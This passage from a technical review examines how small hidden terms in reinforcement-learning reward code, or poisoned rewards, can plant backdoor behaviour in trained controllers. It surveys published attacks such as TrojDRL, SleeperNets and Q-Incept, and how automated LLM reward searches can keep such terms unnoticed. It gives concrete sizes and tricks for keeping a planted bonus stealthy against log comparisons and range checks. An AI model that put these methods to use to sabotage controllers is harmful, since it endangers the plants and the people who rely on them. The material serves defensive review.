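Occasional visits may not be enough either. Suppose the learner's estimate for draining is already correct at 9.95, while its estimate for waiting starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. With a bonus of 0.06, each try at waiting gives a result of 0.95 + 0.06 + 0.9 · 9.95 = 9.965, so the estimate passes 9.95 only after 62 tries. If the learner picks a random action on 10% of its steps, it waits on about one visit in 20 to a high tank. If one run in 100 begins with a high tank, it takes roughly 118,000 runs before waiting has the higher estimate. With a bonus of 1, it would take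 24 tries, or about 46,000 runs.

The same reward code can therefore produce a safe controller in one training run and an unsafe one in a run that is longer or has more varied starting states, which a careful team might add to make the controller more robust. Testing the first controller gives the team little information about the second. These figures are for a table of separate values. A neural network shares what it learns between similar states, so the number of visits it needs can only be found by experiment.

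### The smallest change that works

Security researchers have studied the same question from the attacker's side, asking how much the rewards must change before a learner adopts the policy the attacker wants. In all their results, the size of that change depends on some form of action gap. The results differ in what the attacker knows and can alter, which determines whether a result applies to a line in a reward file.

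In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target policy and looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes this policy better than every other policy by at least a margin ε. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are about 10⁷⁰ other policies, each of which adds a constraint. But Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target only has to beat its *neighbours* by that margin, and these are the 400 policies that differ from it in a single state. When the attacker may change only the rewards, the problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. They credit this result to Ma and colleagues (2019) as well as to their own earlier paper.

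They also give lower and upper bounds on the size of the attack needed. If the target policy for the tank is to wait forever, its value in the high state is 9.5, and switching to draining would bring 9.95, which is 0.45 more. For attacks on rewards alone, measured by the largest change to any one reward, the bounds are 0.0225 and 0.45. The tank attains the lower bound, since raising the reward for waiting by 0.0225 and lowering the rewards for draining and for every normal step by the same amount makes the two returns tie at 9.725.

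Such a change is small but visible, because every normal step would log 0.9775 instead of 1. If size is measured as the sum of all the changes, the smallest one that works is a single bonus of 0.045, which leaves the log of normal operation the same. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that an attacker keeps the change small to avoid detection, but for reward code the choice of measure matters a great deal, because a comparison of average rewards in ordinary runs would catch the spread-out change and miss the bonus.

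Their attacker knows the original rewards and the transition probabilities, but not which learning algorithm the victim uses. In their *offline* setting, the attacker alters the reward function once, before training, as an edit to a reward file does. Whoever makes the edit can see the original reward and may also be able to run the simulator. However, the offline victim computes its policy from complete knowledge of the environment, so the bounds don't address whether a learner would ever visit the trigger states.

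### Thresholds for a learner

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study a victim that learns from experience by Q-learning, the table-based method in the tank calculations. The attacker may change each reward by at most Δ. They prove that, whatever the attacker does, every learned value ends up within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value. Two values can therefore move towards each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), and an action gap larger than that survives. This gives a threshold below which every attack fails:

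Δ₁ = (1 − γ) · (smallest action gap) / 2

They also find a threshold above which an attack exists:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 · (largest action gap that the attacker has to overturn)

In the tank, the only real choice is in the high state, where the gap is 0.045. With p = 0.05, Δ₁ is 0.00225 and Δ₃ is 0.04275. With p = 1, they rise to 0.045 and 0.855. When Δ is between Δ₁ and Δ₃, the theorems don't settle whether a change to the rewards can succeed. For the tank with p = 0.05, the arithmetic above settles this for a fixed change, which can succeed once Δ exceeds 0.0225.

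The attacker in this paper knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and it sees the learner's current table of values at every step. A fixed line of reward code is a weaker special case, so the lower threshold covers it too. Approvers can use this threshold when a second team rewrites the reward from the design document. If the two versions never differ by more than Δ for any state and action, the difference cannot overturn an action gap larger than 20Δ at a discount of 0.9. At 0.99 the gap has to be larger than 200Δ, so a tolerance of 0.001 protects only decisions with an action gap above 0.2.

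The attack behind the upper threshold depends only on the state and the action, so a line of code could carry it out. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks *non-adaptive* and show that they can be slow, because the learner has to try every action in every state. In bad cases, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states. A faster attack adjusts the rewards to the learner's current values and takes only polynomially many steps, but it requires a larger Δ and only a few target states. An ordinary reward function can't carry out this attack because it doesn't receive the learner's values. If reward code reads the learner's internal state, a reviewer should ask why.

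Zhang and colleagues also suggest defending against this by designing the reward so that good and bad actions get very different rewards. This has no drawback for the tank, where raising p from 0.05 to 1 leaves the honest controller's behaviour unchanged. In a real plant, a large penalty can distort the trade-offs with other terms, so the defence is most useful for hazards that the controller should avoid almost regardless of those terms.

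### Tasks that resist changes to the reward

Two other papers show that in some tasks, an attacker who changes only the rewards cannot succeed, or cannot succeed without changing them a lot. Both rely on assumptions that a hidden bonus violates.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who must keep every altered reward between 0 and 1 and cannot change the reward for the target policy's own actions. They construct a two-state task in which no such attack works. Each run lasts two steps. In either state, the action "stay" keeps the system in place and "switch" moves it to the other state. The reward for staying is 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and the reward for switching is 1 in both. The attacker wants the learner always to stay.

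From the first state, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for switching no lower than 0, so switching and then staying in the second state still earns 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker always succeeds if it can also override the learner's actions or if it can alter rewards without limit, even without knowing the environment beforehand.

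They forbid changes to the target policy's rewards because their attacker sits between the environment and the learner and tries to keep the total change to the rewards small. If the attacker changed the target policy's rewards, that total would keep growing at every step after the learner adopted the policy. Someone who edits a file makes the change only once, so this reason doesn't apply to them. In the two-state task, adding a bonus of 0.06 for staying in the first state means the target policy earns 0.62 there. If the rewards for switching are also cut to 0, the target policy is the best policy in both states, and every reward is still between 0 and 1.

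*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete test for *linear* tasks, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. An attacker who wants the learner to adopt a target policy faces a constraint in these tasks, because changing the reward for one action also changes it for others with similar features. The test looks for a new linear reward that keeps the target policy's own rewards the same and makes its action beat every alternative by a margin ε in every state it visits. If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can impose the target policy with a total amount of tampering that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. If it is zero or negative, the tampering needed for any successful attack grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard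 learner with no defences.

The test reproduces the earlier results as special cases. With a separate feature for each state and action, it gives Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold, and for Rangi and colleagues' two-state task it gives ε = −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried it on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot, after training a network to find linear features for them. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted that an attack would work, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where the test predicted failure. The prediction applies to the learned features, which varied between training runs, so the same task could come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the guarantee may not hold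 for the original task.

The attacker in the main theorem knows the features, the rewards and the transitions. A line of reward code doesn't have to be linear in the features, since an `if` can single out one state and one action, and it can reward the target action directly. An approver therefore shouldn't treat a "robust" result on this test as evidence that a task is safe from a hidden term. Rangi and colleagues' task would pass the test, even though a bonus of 0.06 is enough to help change its best policy.

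## Experiments with policies trained on altered rewards

The thresholds in the previous section come from exact calculations and from learners that keep a table of values. Most practical controllers are neural networks, and only experiments can show whether a small change to the reward affects them in the same way. In the ideal experiment, a team would train one policy on reward code without a hidden term and another on the same code with one conditional line added, then compare the two policies inside and outside the trigger states.

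Security researchers have mostly studied a more powerful attacker than someone who edits a reward file. In their experiments, the attacker usually rewrites the learner's data during training and often adds an artificial mark to the observation, which reward code cannot do. The results are still useful, but each one needs a judgement about how far it applies to reward code.

### Image patches and fixed rewards

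Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, reported what they believed was the first training-time backdoor in a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). They trained agents on six Atari games. In a small share of the training steps, they stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch on a corner of the game image and replaced the reward. The agent received +1 for an action the attackers had picked and −1 for any other. Both values are within the normal range of rewards in that setup, so the values alone would not look odd.

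Altering 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the backdoor. With the patch on the screen, the agents chose the attackers' action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, an agent with the backdoor lost a life after 24 steps on average once the patch appeared, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 steps and the normal agent 613, a small difference given how much the results varied.

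In that version of the attack, Kiourti and colleagues also overrode some of the agent's actions during training. In a weaker version that changed only the images and rewards, the agent lost a life after 26 steps, which is almost as bad. The weaker version is more relevant to reward code, because a reward function can't override actions either.

The reward rule in this experiment is an ordinary `if` that could be written in one line of code. Its condition is unrealistic, because the patch never appears in the game unless someone adds it. Kiourti and colleagues also tested only agents that choose from a short list of actions. They thought that controllers with continuous outputs, such as a valve position, were probably vulnerable too, but they had not demonstrated it.

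### When fixed rewards fail

In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that fixed rewards of this kind sometimes cannot work, and gave two small tasks as examples.

In one task, the attackers' action ends the run, while another action lets it continue. The trigger can appear again on later steps, and each of those steps gives another bonus. If the discount factor is high enough, an agent that continues earns a higher return than one that takes the attackers' action. A larger bonus doesn't help the attackers, because it raises both returns in proportion. In the other task, a fast route and a slow route lead to the same finish. The slow route has more steps on which the trigger might appear, so the bonuses give it a higher return. The agent then takes the slow route even when no trigger is present, which worsens its ordinary performance.

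This problem is worse for a hidden term in reward code, because a controller can often bring about the trigger states. Suppose the tank controller had an extra action that fills a normal tank, with the usual reward of 1 for that step. With the bonus of 0.06, waiting forever in a high tank is worth 10.1, so filling a normal tank would be worth 1 + 0.9 · 10.1 = 10.09, more than the 10 available from leaving it alone. The controller would fill the tank in every run, and anyone who plotted the level would see it. So ordinary operation can reveal a large hidden term, but not an image patch.

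SleeperNets avoids both failures by making the altered rewards depend on the rewards the agent is currently getting. The attacker waits for an episode to finish, marks a few observations, and sets their rewards so that the later consequences of the action no longer count. The attacker also makes a matching correction to the previous step's reward, which keeps the value of ordinary states the same. Ordinary reward code can't do this because it runs during the episode, before the outcome is available.

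Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six tasks, using PPO and three training runs per setting. At the best settings, the agents took the attackers' action 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and their ordinary return was at least 96.5% of a normal agent's. The 96.5% figure came from a simulated robot car task, where the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, so a real loss could easily go undetected.

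The comparison attack in the same paper is more informative about reward code. It is the weaker version of TrojDRL, which gives a fixed reward of +c for the attackers' chosen action and −c for any other, and does not override actions. The table gives its best results.

| Task | Fixed reward c | Attackers' action taken when the trigger is present | Ordinary return, as a share of a normal agent's |
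|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 0.1 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Robot car | 1 | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Breakout | 5 | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert (Atari game) | 5 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Car racing | 10 | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Motorway merging | 40 | 57.2% | 91.4% |

In three of the six tasks, a fixed conditional reward produced the behaviour almost every time, with little or no loss of ordinary return. In car racing, the attack ruined the agent's driving, which any test would reveal. Halving c brought the ordinary return back to 96.2%, but the agent then obeyed the trigger only 18.1% of the time. In the merging task, a reward of 40 for a single step worked only a little more than half the time. It would also be conspicuous in a reward file, because a whole episode normally scores about 15.

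### Rewards kept within the normal range

In Q*bert, normal rewards are between 0 and 1, but the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks both produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 when their rewards were not limited. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simple check for rewards outside the normal range would catch both attacks. The clipping that many training pipelines apply would also remove much of their effect. Rathbun et al. therefore asked what an attacker can do with rewards that stay within the range.

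In some tasks, changing the rewards alone achieves nothing. In an example task, one action ends the run immediately with a reward of 0, and another leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. At a discount of 0.9, the second action is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the action gap is 9. An attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1 can raise the value of the first action by at most 1, which is far too little to close the gap.

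A range check therefore protects decisions with a large action gap but may not protect those with a small one. The tank's bonus of 0.05 would pass the check because it never raises the reward above the normal 1.00.

Rathbun and colleagues propose an attack, Q-Incept, that gets around the limit by also changing the record of what the agent did, which a reward function cannot do. When the agent does well in a step, the attacker marks the observation and records the target action in place of the real one. The learner then credits the target action with a good outcome that it did not cause.

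Q-Incept was tested on seven tasks, with five training runs each. The agents took the action tied to the trigger 100% of the time in five tasks, 93% in CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network, and 62% in motorway merging. Under the same limit on rewards, SleeperNets and TrojDRL never exceeded 6% in CAGE-2 or in merging.

Rathbun and colleagues also ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without the false action records, keeping its choice of steps and its altered rewards. The success rate stayed below 5%. This is the paper's most relevant result for reward code, since it suggests that rewards within the normal range can be too weak to plant the behaviour. But SleeperNets, which changes only observations and rewards, still reached 100% on Breakout with rewards limited to that range, though it reached 0% on Frogger.

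Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much single actions matter. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, while one wrong move in Frogger can end the attempt. In the previous section's terms, Breakout's action gaps are small most of the time, while Frogger has some very large ones. The gap rule would predict this, but the explanation came after the results, so it doesn't test the theory.

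They give a similar explanation for the merging task. All its rewards are positive, so an attacker who stays within their range can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward. They suggest that a task's design can itself limit backdoors. However, the attack's success rose from 62% to 93% when the attacker started with a fully trained estimate of the action values.

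On Q*bert, the agent obeyed the trigger reliably only when it occurred often enough in training. Altering 0.03% of the 15 million training steps, or about 4,500 steps, made the agent obey 98% of the time. Altering 0.01%, or about 1,500 steps, made it obey 21% of the time. Similarly, in the tank calculation, the bonus changes nothing until the learner has collected it often enough. Using a neural network evidently doesn't remove that requirement, although these results cover only one game and one kind of trigger.

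The attack had little effect on ordinary performance. DQN agents trained on Q*bert averaged 13,724 without the attack and 14,092 or 13,574 with it, depending on how many steps Rathbun and colleagues altered. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

### A fixed reward function throughout training

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attack that stays fixed throughout training, as an edit to a reward file does. The attacker chooses a target policy, and the learner receives

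R(s, a) − Δ · d(a, target action in s)

where R is the honest reward and d is the distance between the action taken and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty doesn't depend on the learner's estimates, and the attacker leaves the observations alone.

Xu and Singh ran the attack on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They repeated each experiment ten times. With a large enough Δ, the agents mostly took actions close to the target policy's. With a very small Δ, the agents sometimes behaved as if there were no attack, and Xu and Singh suggest that the target policy was then no longer the best under the altered reward. This looks like the kind of threshold that theory predicts for tabular learners.

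In other runs, the attacker had a fixed budget and stopped changing the rewards when it ran out. If the budget was large enough, the agents often kept following the target policy for the rest of training. They had learned to avoid the other actions, so they rarely tried them and had little chance to discover that the penalties were gone. An early curriculum bonus that drops to zero could have a lasting effect on a policy in the same way. A cruder attack, which changed the reward at every step, used up its budget early, and the agents were then more likely to recover.

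The experiment still differs from a hidden term in two ways. The altered reward applies in every state, so the agent's ordinary behaviour changes as well. The formula also requires a complete target policy for comparison, which is far more to specify than a condition on a level or a temperature.

### Rarely visited states as triggers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a hidden term in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who proved the learning thresholds in the previous section.) They changed only the rewards during training, and used ranges of ordinary measured quantities as triggers, chosen because a normal policy rarely visits them.

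They used three simulated tasks:

- **CartPole.** The controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of centre, and the planted behaviour is to keep pushing right.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot hops forward by applying torque at three joints. The trigger is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees.
- **Walker2D.** A two-legged robot walks forward using six joints. The trigger is a head that leans back more than 34 degrees.

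For the two robots, the planted behaviour is a fixed set of torques that makes the robot fall. Zhang and colleagues trained the CartPole controller with deep Q-learning and the robot controllers with PPO, and repeated every experiment five times.

The attacker first trains a normal policy. The target policy matches it except in the trigger states, where it takes the bad action. The attacker then looks for the reward changes with the lowest sum of squares, over all states and actions, that make the target policy's action better than every other action by a margin ε in every state. Rakhsha and colleagues solved a similar problem for small tasks, but Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. It learns the changes with a neural network and keeps updating them during training, so they are larger where the target action still looks poor and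 smaller where it already looks good.

The table shows how much the return changed compared with a normally trained policy, at six values of the margin. "Without" and "with" refer to the trigger.

| Margin ε | CartPole, without | CartPole, with | Hopper, without | Hopper, with | Walker2D, without | Walker2D, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.70% | −4.74% | −22.64% | −72.08% | −9.02% | −63.78% |
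| 0.1 | −2.76% | −13.79% | −23.42% | −68.35% | −3.78% | −60.97% |
| 0.25 | −1.91% | −21.98% | −6.72% | −85.01% | −4.59% | −71.27% |
| 0.5 | −2.33% | −25.65% | −2.18% | −82.31% | −25.57% | −84.87% |
| 2.0 | −1.27% | −34.48% | −6.14% | −85.57% | −20.56% | −83.76% |
| 4.0 | −0.63% | −70.69% | −19.36% | −78.50% | −23.91% | −89.16% |

The paper's headline results are a loss in return of 2.18% without the trigger and 82.31% with it for Hopper, and 4.59% and 71.27% for Walker2D. Zhang and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. At 0.5, Walker2D would have lost a quarter of its ordinary return, and an approver with a normal policy for comparison would probably have noticed. The headline figures fairly represent what an attacker could achieve by running several trainings and picking the best one, but they aren't typical of the method.

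The losses don't follow a clear pattern either. In Hopper, ordinary performance fell most at the two smallest margins. The table gives one figure per setting without the spread across the five runs, so some of this may be chance. The paper's text gives the largest ordinary loss for Walker2D as 23.91%, but its table lists 25.57%.

The trigger by itself does little harm. A normally trained Hopper policy scored 3,486 without it and 3,449 with it, and a normally trained Walker2D policy scored 3,541 without it and 3,350 with it. The large drops in score therefore come from what the policies learned from the altered rewards.

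### What Zhang and colleagues measured as stealth

Zhang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because it reduces ordinary return only slightly and makes only small changes to the rewards. They didn't test it against a detector or a human reviewer. To assess the size of the changes, they compared their method with simpler attacks on CartPole, where the maximum return is 500.

One of the simpler attacks comes closest of any in these papers to the ideal experiment. It applies a fixed penalty to every action except the target action in the trigger states, and changes nothing else. A conditional line in reward code could do the same. The resulting controller scored 497 without the trigger and 9 with it, so the attack worked about as well as Zhang and colleagues' own method, which scored 497 and 8.

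Their method made smaller changes than the fixed penalty. By their measure, the changes came to 1.64 in the trigger states, compared with 4.00 for the fixed penalty, and to 1.58 over all states, compared with 1.75. The method does this by spreading small changes over many ordinary states, and together these changes steer the policy in the trigger states.

Whether this counts as stealth depends on where someone looks. A monitor for large single rewards would be more likely to flag the fixed penalty. But the spread-out changes affect the rewards in ordinary runs, where a comparison with the honest reward could reveal them. Reward code that reproduced them would also need a neural network or a long list of corrections, which reviewers would be right to question, while the fixed penalty needs only a line or two. The size of the total change to the rewards is therefore a poor measure of how hard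 a planted term would be to find in code.

The CartPole results call for some caution. In the main experiment, the return with the trigger fell only to 136 even at the largest margin, but in the comparison it fell to 8 with nominally the same method. The experiments evidently differed in setup, and the outcome seems sensitive to details of the setup.

Zhang and colleagues set the trigger themselves, by placing the cart at the trigger position at the start of a run or by changing the head angle that the robot's policy observes. Their tests therefore don't show what happens when a system drifts into a trigger state on its own and perhaps stays there for hours. The researchers also acknowledge that the behaviour they used is easy to produce. A walking robot falls over after almost any wrong movement, so teaching it to fall is much easier than teaching it to pursue a different goal competently.

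### How close the experiments come to reward code

A planted term in a reward file has a fixed rule, applies in states that the system can reach by itself, and does not change the rest of the training data. The table compares the experiments on these points.

| Experiment | Reward rule | Trigger | Other data altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues | Fixed | Image patch | Observations, and actions in the stronger version |
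| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | Depends on the finished episode | Mark in the observation | Observations |
| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | Depends on the rewards seen so far | Mark in the observation | Observations and recorded actions |
| Xu and Singh | Fixed | None, applies everywhere | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, main method | Updated during training | Range of measured values | None in training |
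| Zhang and colleagues, fixed-penalty comparison | Fixed | Range of measured values | None in training |

Only the fixed-penalty comparison meets all three conditions, and it covers CartPole, one of the simplest tasks in the field. There is therefore good evidence that a few conditional lines in the reward code can plant a behaviour in a neural-network policy for CartPole, but only indirect evidence for larger tasks. The indirect evidence is still fairly strong, because fixed rewards worked on several harder tasks when the trigger was a mark in the observation, and the failures mostly occurred where the theory predicts them.

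One advantage of an artificial mark for the attacker is that the network can separate marked observations from all others. In a plant, trigger states are close to ordinary ones. A tank at 91% of its height looks much like one at 89%, so a network that learns to wait at one level may also wait at the other. This could weaken the planted behaviour or spread it to states that ordinary tests cover. Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments give some evidence on this, since their triggers are ranges of continuous measurements. The larger losses of ordinary return in Walker2D may partly reflect such spreading.

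None of these experiments involves a power grid, a building, a traffic system or an industrial process. CAGE-2 is the closest to infrastructure, and there the attacks that altered only observations and rewards almost always failed when the rewards had to stay within the normal range. The results from games and robots may not carry over to plants. Plants often tolerate a wrong action for a while, so their action gaps are small and they are more exposed to a hidden term. But they also have protective equipment and operators who can step in, which simulated robots lack.

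Rules outside the policy can also limit the effect of a hidden term. RL2Grid's rule against acting while every line is below 95% of capacity would block a hidden term that applies only at lower loads, but it would offer no protection once a line reaches 95%, when a wrong action is likely to do the most damage.

The experiments also provide little evidence about accidental hidden terms. In all of them, someone chose the planted behaviour and adjusted the size of the reward, or the number of altered steps, until the attack worked. Without that tuning, a sign error or a forgotten bonus may be too small to matter, or so large that it ruins ordinary performance, and an approver can't use the attack results to estimate how often it will fall in between. A team could study this directly by adding typical coding mistakes to the reward of an open simulator such as Grid2Op and training a policy on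 each version.

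## How language models write reward code

Engineers have traditionally written reward code by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used *large language models*, programs that learn from huge collections of text and can write computer code. A model can produce dozens of candidate rewards for one task, and researchers usually choose which one to keep by an automatic score. Nobody has to read the code, so an accidental hidden term can remain if the score doesn't depend on it.

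### Fixed terms or free-form code

The more restrictive design gives the model a set of reward terms written by people. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues used it in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023). One model fills in a text template that describes how the robot should move, and a second turns this description into code that calls the prewritten terms and sets their parameters. For the toy heating controller, the prewritten terms would be comfort, energy and wear, and the model would choose only the target temperature and the weights. It could choose a bad weight but couldn't add a bonus for a state that nobody had thought about.

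In the other design, the model writes the whole reward function. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain English, a short Python description of the robot and its surroundings, a list of useful mathematical functions, and sometimes an example of a reward that worked for a similar task. GPT-4 then wrote the reward code, with any conditions and formulas it chose.

In two cube-lifting tasks, reward code that used conditional statements to separate approaching, grasping and lifting trained better policies than code that only added the terms together. An `if` statement alone is therefore no more suspicious in generated code than in hand-written code.

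Xie and colleagues also let users improve a reward by commenting on the trained policy. The users saw a video of the robot and its learning curve, but no code. In one case, they asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, and it lay upside down until they specified which way up its body should be. This feedback can correct anything visible in the video, but users would not notice a reward term for a state that the video doesn't show.

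### The early results

Xie and colleagues tested their rewards on 17 simulated object-handling tasks. On 13 of them, policies trained on these rewards roughly matched or beat policies trained on rewards written by experts. They also ran two policies on a real robot arm, which picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the worked examples and added an automatic search over many candidate rewards. Its rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the training settings suited those rewards, so the comparison did not disadvantage the humans in these respects. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same task metric as the comparison, so the result mainly shows that its search is good at raising that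 metric.

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely the generated rewards correlated with the human-written ones on nine of the tasks. Most of the generated rewards that outperformed the human-written ones correlated only weakly with them. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases a reward with a negative correlation did much better than the human-written one.

This makes generated rewards harder to approve. A successful generated reward would often fail a comparison with a second team's version even if it had no faults. Weakly correlated rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. The shaping term for the tank changed single rewards by as much as 0.5 without changing the best policy. An unfamiliar reward's correlation with a familiar one therefore doesn't show whether the unfamiliar one is harmful.

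### One round of a reward search

Most later systems follow the loop that Ma and colleagues used in Eureka:

1. **Input.** The language model receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the states and actions. A script removes the rest, including any existing reward.
2. **Candidates.** The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Each must return the total reward and the value of every term separately.
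3. **Training.** The program trains one policy per candidate, always with the same algorithm and settings. Some candidates crash, but in every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
4. **Selection.** The program scores each policy by the task metric, such as the success rate, and picks the best candidate.
5. **Feedback.** The model receives the best reward's code, its score, and the values of its separate terms at several points during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

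The loop runs for five rounds, and the program keeps the best reward from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, generating 400 candidate rewards for each.

A toy search for the water tank shows what step 4 can miss. Suppose again that one training run in 100 begins with a high tank, and that the metric is the share of steps spent in the normal state over 100-step test runs. The model writes three candidates. Candidate A is the reward without a hidden term. Candidate B adds the same bonus of 0.06 for waiting when the tank is high, perhaps to reduce wear on the valve. Candidate C refers to a variable that doesn't exist.

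| Candidate | What its policy does in a high tank | Score if every test run begins normal | Score if one test run in 100 begins high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drains | 100% | 99.99% |
| B | waits forever | 100% | 99% |
| C | no policy, because the code crashes | none | none |

If every test run begins in the normal state, A and B get the same score, and the search may build the next round on B. With one high start in 100 tests, the scores differ by about one percentage point. That is enough to decide this toy case, but real tasks are noisier. In a later paper, the success rate on one robot task had a standard deviation of about 9 points across training runs.

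Step 5 doesn't help much either. B's bonus averages 0.0006 per step, compared with about 1 for the main term. In a summary of average values, a term that matters in a few states looks almost the same as one that does nothing.

### Newer searches

Eureka keeps only the best reward from the previous round, while *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all earlier rewards in a tree, in which each branch is a series of edits. The program favors branches that have scored well or have seldom been tried, and also uses the language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The model then changes a term, adjusts the weights, or combines the reward with a high-scoring one from another branch.

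Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 candidates on seven tasks. They scored the results on a scale where the human reward gets 1 and training directly on the task metric gets 0. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. With the larger GPT-4o, they averaged 2.68 and 2.00. Eureka with the larger model beat RF-Agent with the smaller one, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the search method.

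*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes new kinds of terms, the Guardian smooths and rescales the best reward, and the Evolver combines two rewards from the pool. On six tasks, the method averaged 2.49 on the same type of scale that Gao and colleagues used, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka.

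Despite its name, the Guardian is meant to make training more stable, not to check safety. Removing a well-scaled term that applies in rare states would not be part of its job. Such a term can also spread through the pool, because each new candidate after the first round draws on rewards already there.

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount needed for a robot that has to cross a crowd. It first tests rewards on recorded journeys without training anything, ranking the journeys by simple rules and checking whether the candidate reward ranks them in a similar order. In these rules, success counts most, then progress, then collisions. Next it trains small policies for 8,000 steps each, and only the last three rounds use full training runs of 10 million steps.

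The early tests use recorded journeys, so a term that applies only in states no recording enters can't affect a candidate's ranking in them. The method also assumes that rewards that do well in the early tests will do well after full training. To support this, Zhao and colleagues show that the candidates' scores have similar distributions in all three stages. But the distributions could match even if individual rewards ranked differently from one stage to the next.

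The search produced state-dependent terms that nobody had asked for. The penalty for being near a person grows sharply at short distances, and the reward for heading straight to the goal grows as the robot gets closer to it. Both terms are sensible, but a reviewer has to understand them state by state.

### ARBO, a search run by an agent

In the systems above, a fixed program decides which earlier results the language model sees. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Scripted Search* that this leaves most of the evidence unused. In a tree search on seven robot-hand tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, uses an *agent*, a language model that can run commands and work with files over many steps.

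The agent works in an isolated workspace with a shell, file tools and search. It can read the simulator's code and a log of every earlier candidate reward, with its code, its score, the training curve of each reward term, and the error message if it crashed. The agent writes a new batch of rewards, records its reasoning in a notes file, and saves everything with version control. A fixed schedule determines whether it refines the best reward or starts afresh in each round.

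A separate program trains and scores the policies. The agent has no tool that can start this program, and it can't edit the log. Its instructions forbid it to change the task metric but tell it to read the code that computes the metric. This arrangement prevents the agent from altering its own score, but a reward can still exploit something that the metric leaves out.

Li and colleagues gave ARBO and five other automated search methods the same language model and the same number of candidates, 72 for each walking-robot task and 128 for each of the others. On ten tasks with two robot hands, ARBO's average success rate was 91.8%, while the other five methods averaged 70.7%. The abstract reports this difference of 21 percentage points as a gain of 29.9%, because 91.8 is about 1.3 times 70.7. The same calculation gives a gain of about 16% over Eureka, the best of the five at 79.2%.

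### The power-grid and traffic results

The grid test uses Grid2Op's 14-substation network. The controller has 273 possible actions and has to keep the grid running for four weeks in five-minute steps. The score combines the cost of energy losses, redispatching and curtailment with a heavy charge for every step after a blackout, and places the total on this scale:

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 | an idealised operation with the lowest losses |
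| 80 | a reference run that finishes safely without overloads |
| 0 | a controller that never does anything |
| −100 | a blackout at the start |

On this scale, ARBO scored 192.8% higher than the average of the five other search methods, or about 2.9 times that average. The percentage doesn't compare ARBO with human operators, a hand-written reward or the best competition entries, many of which combine learning with expert rules. Li and colleagues deliberately left out such rules so that the reward alone had to produce the behaviour.

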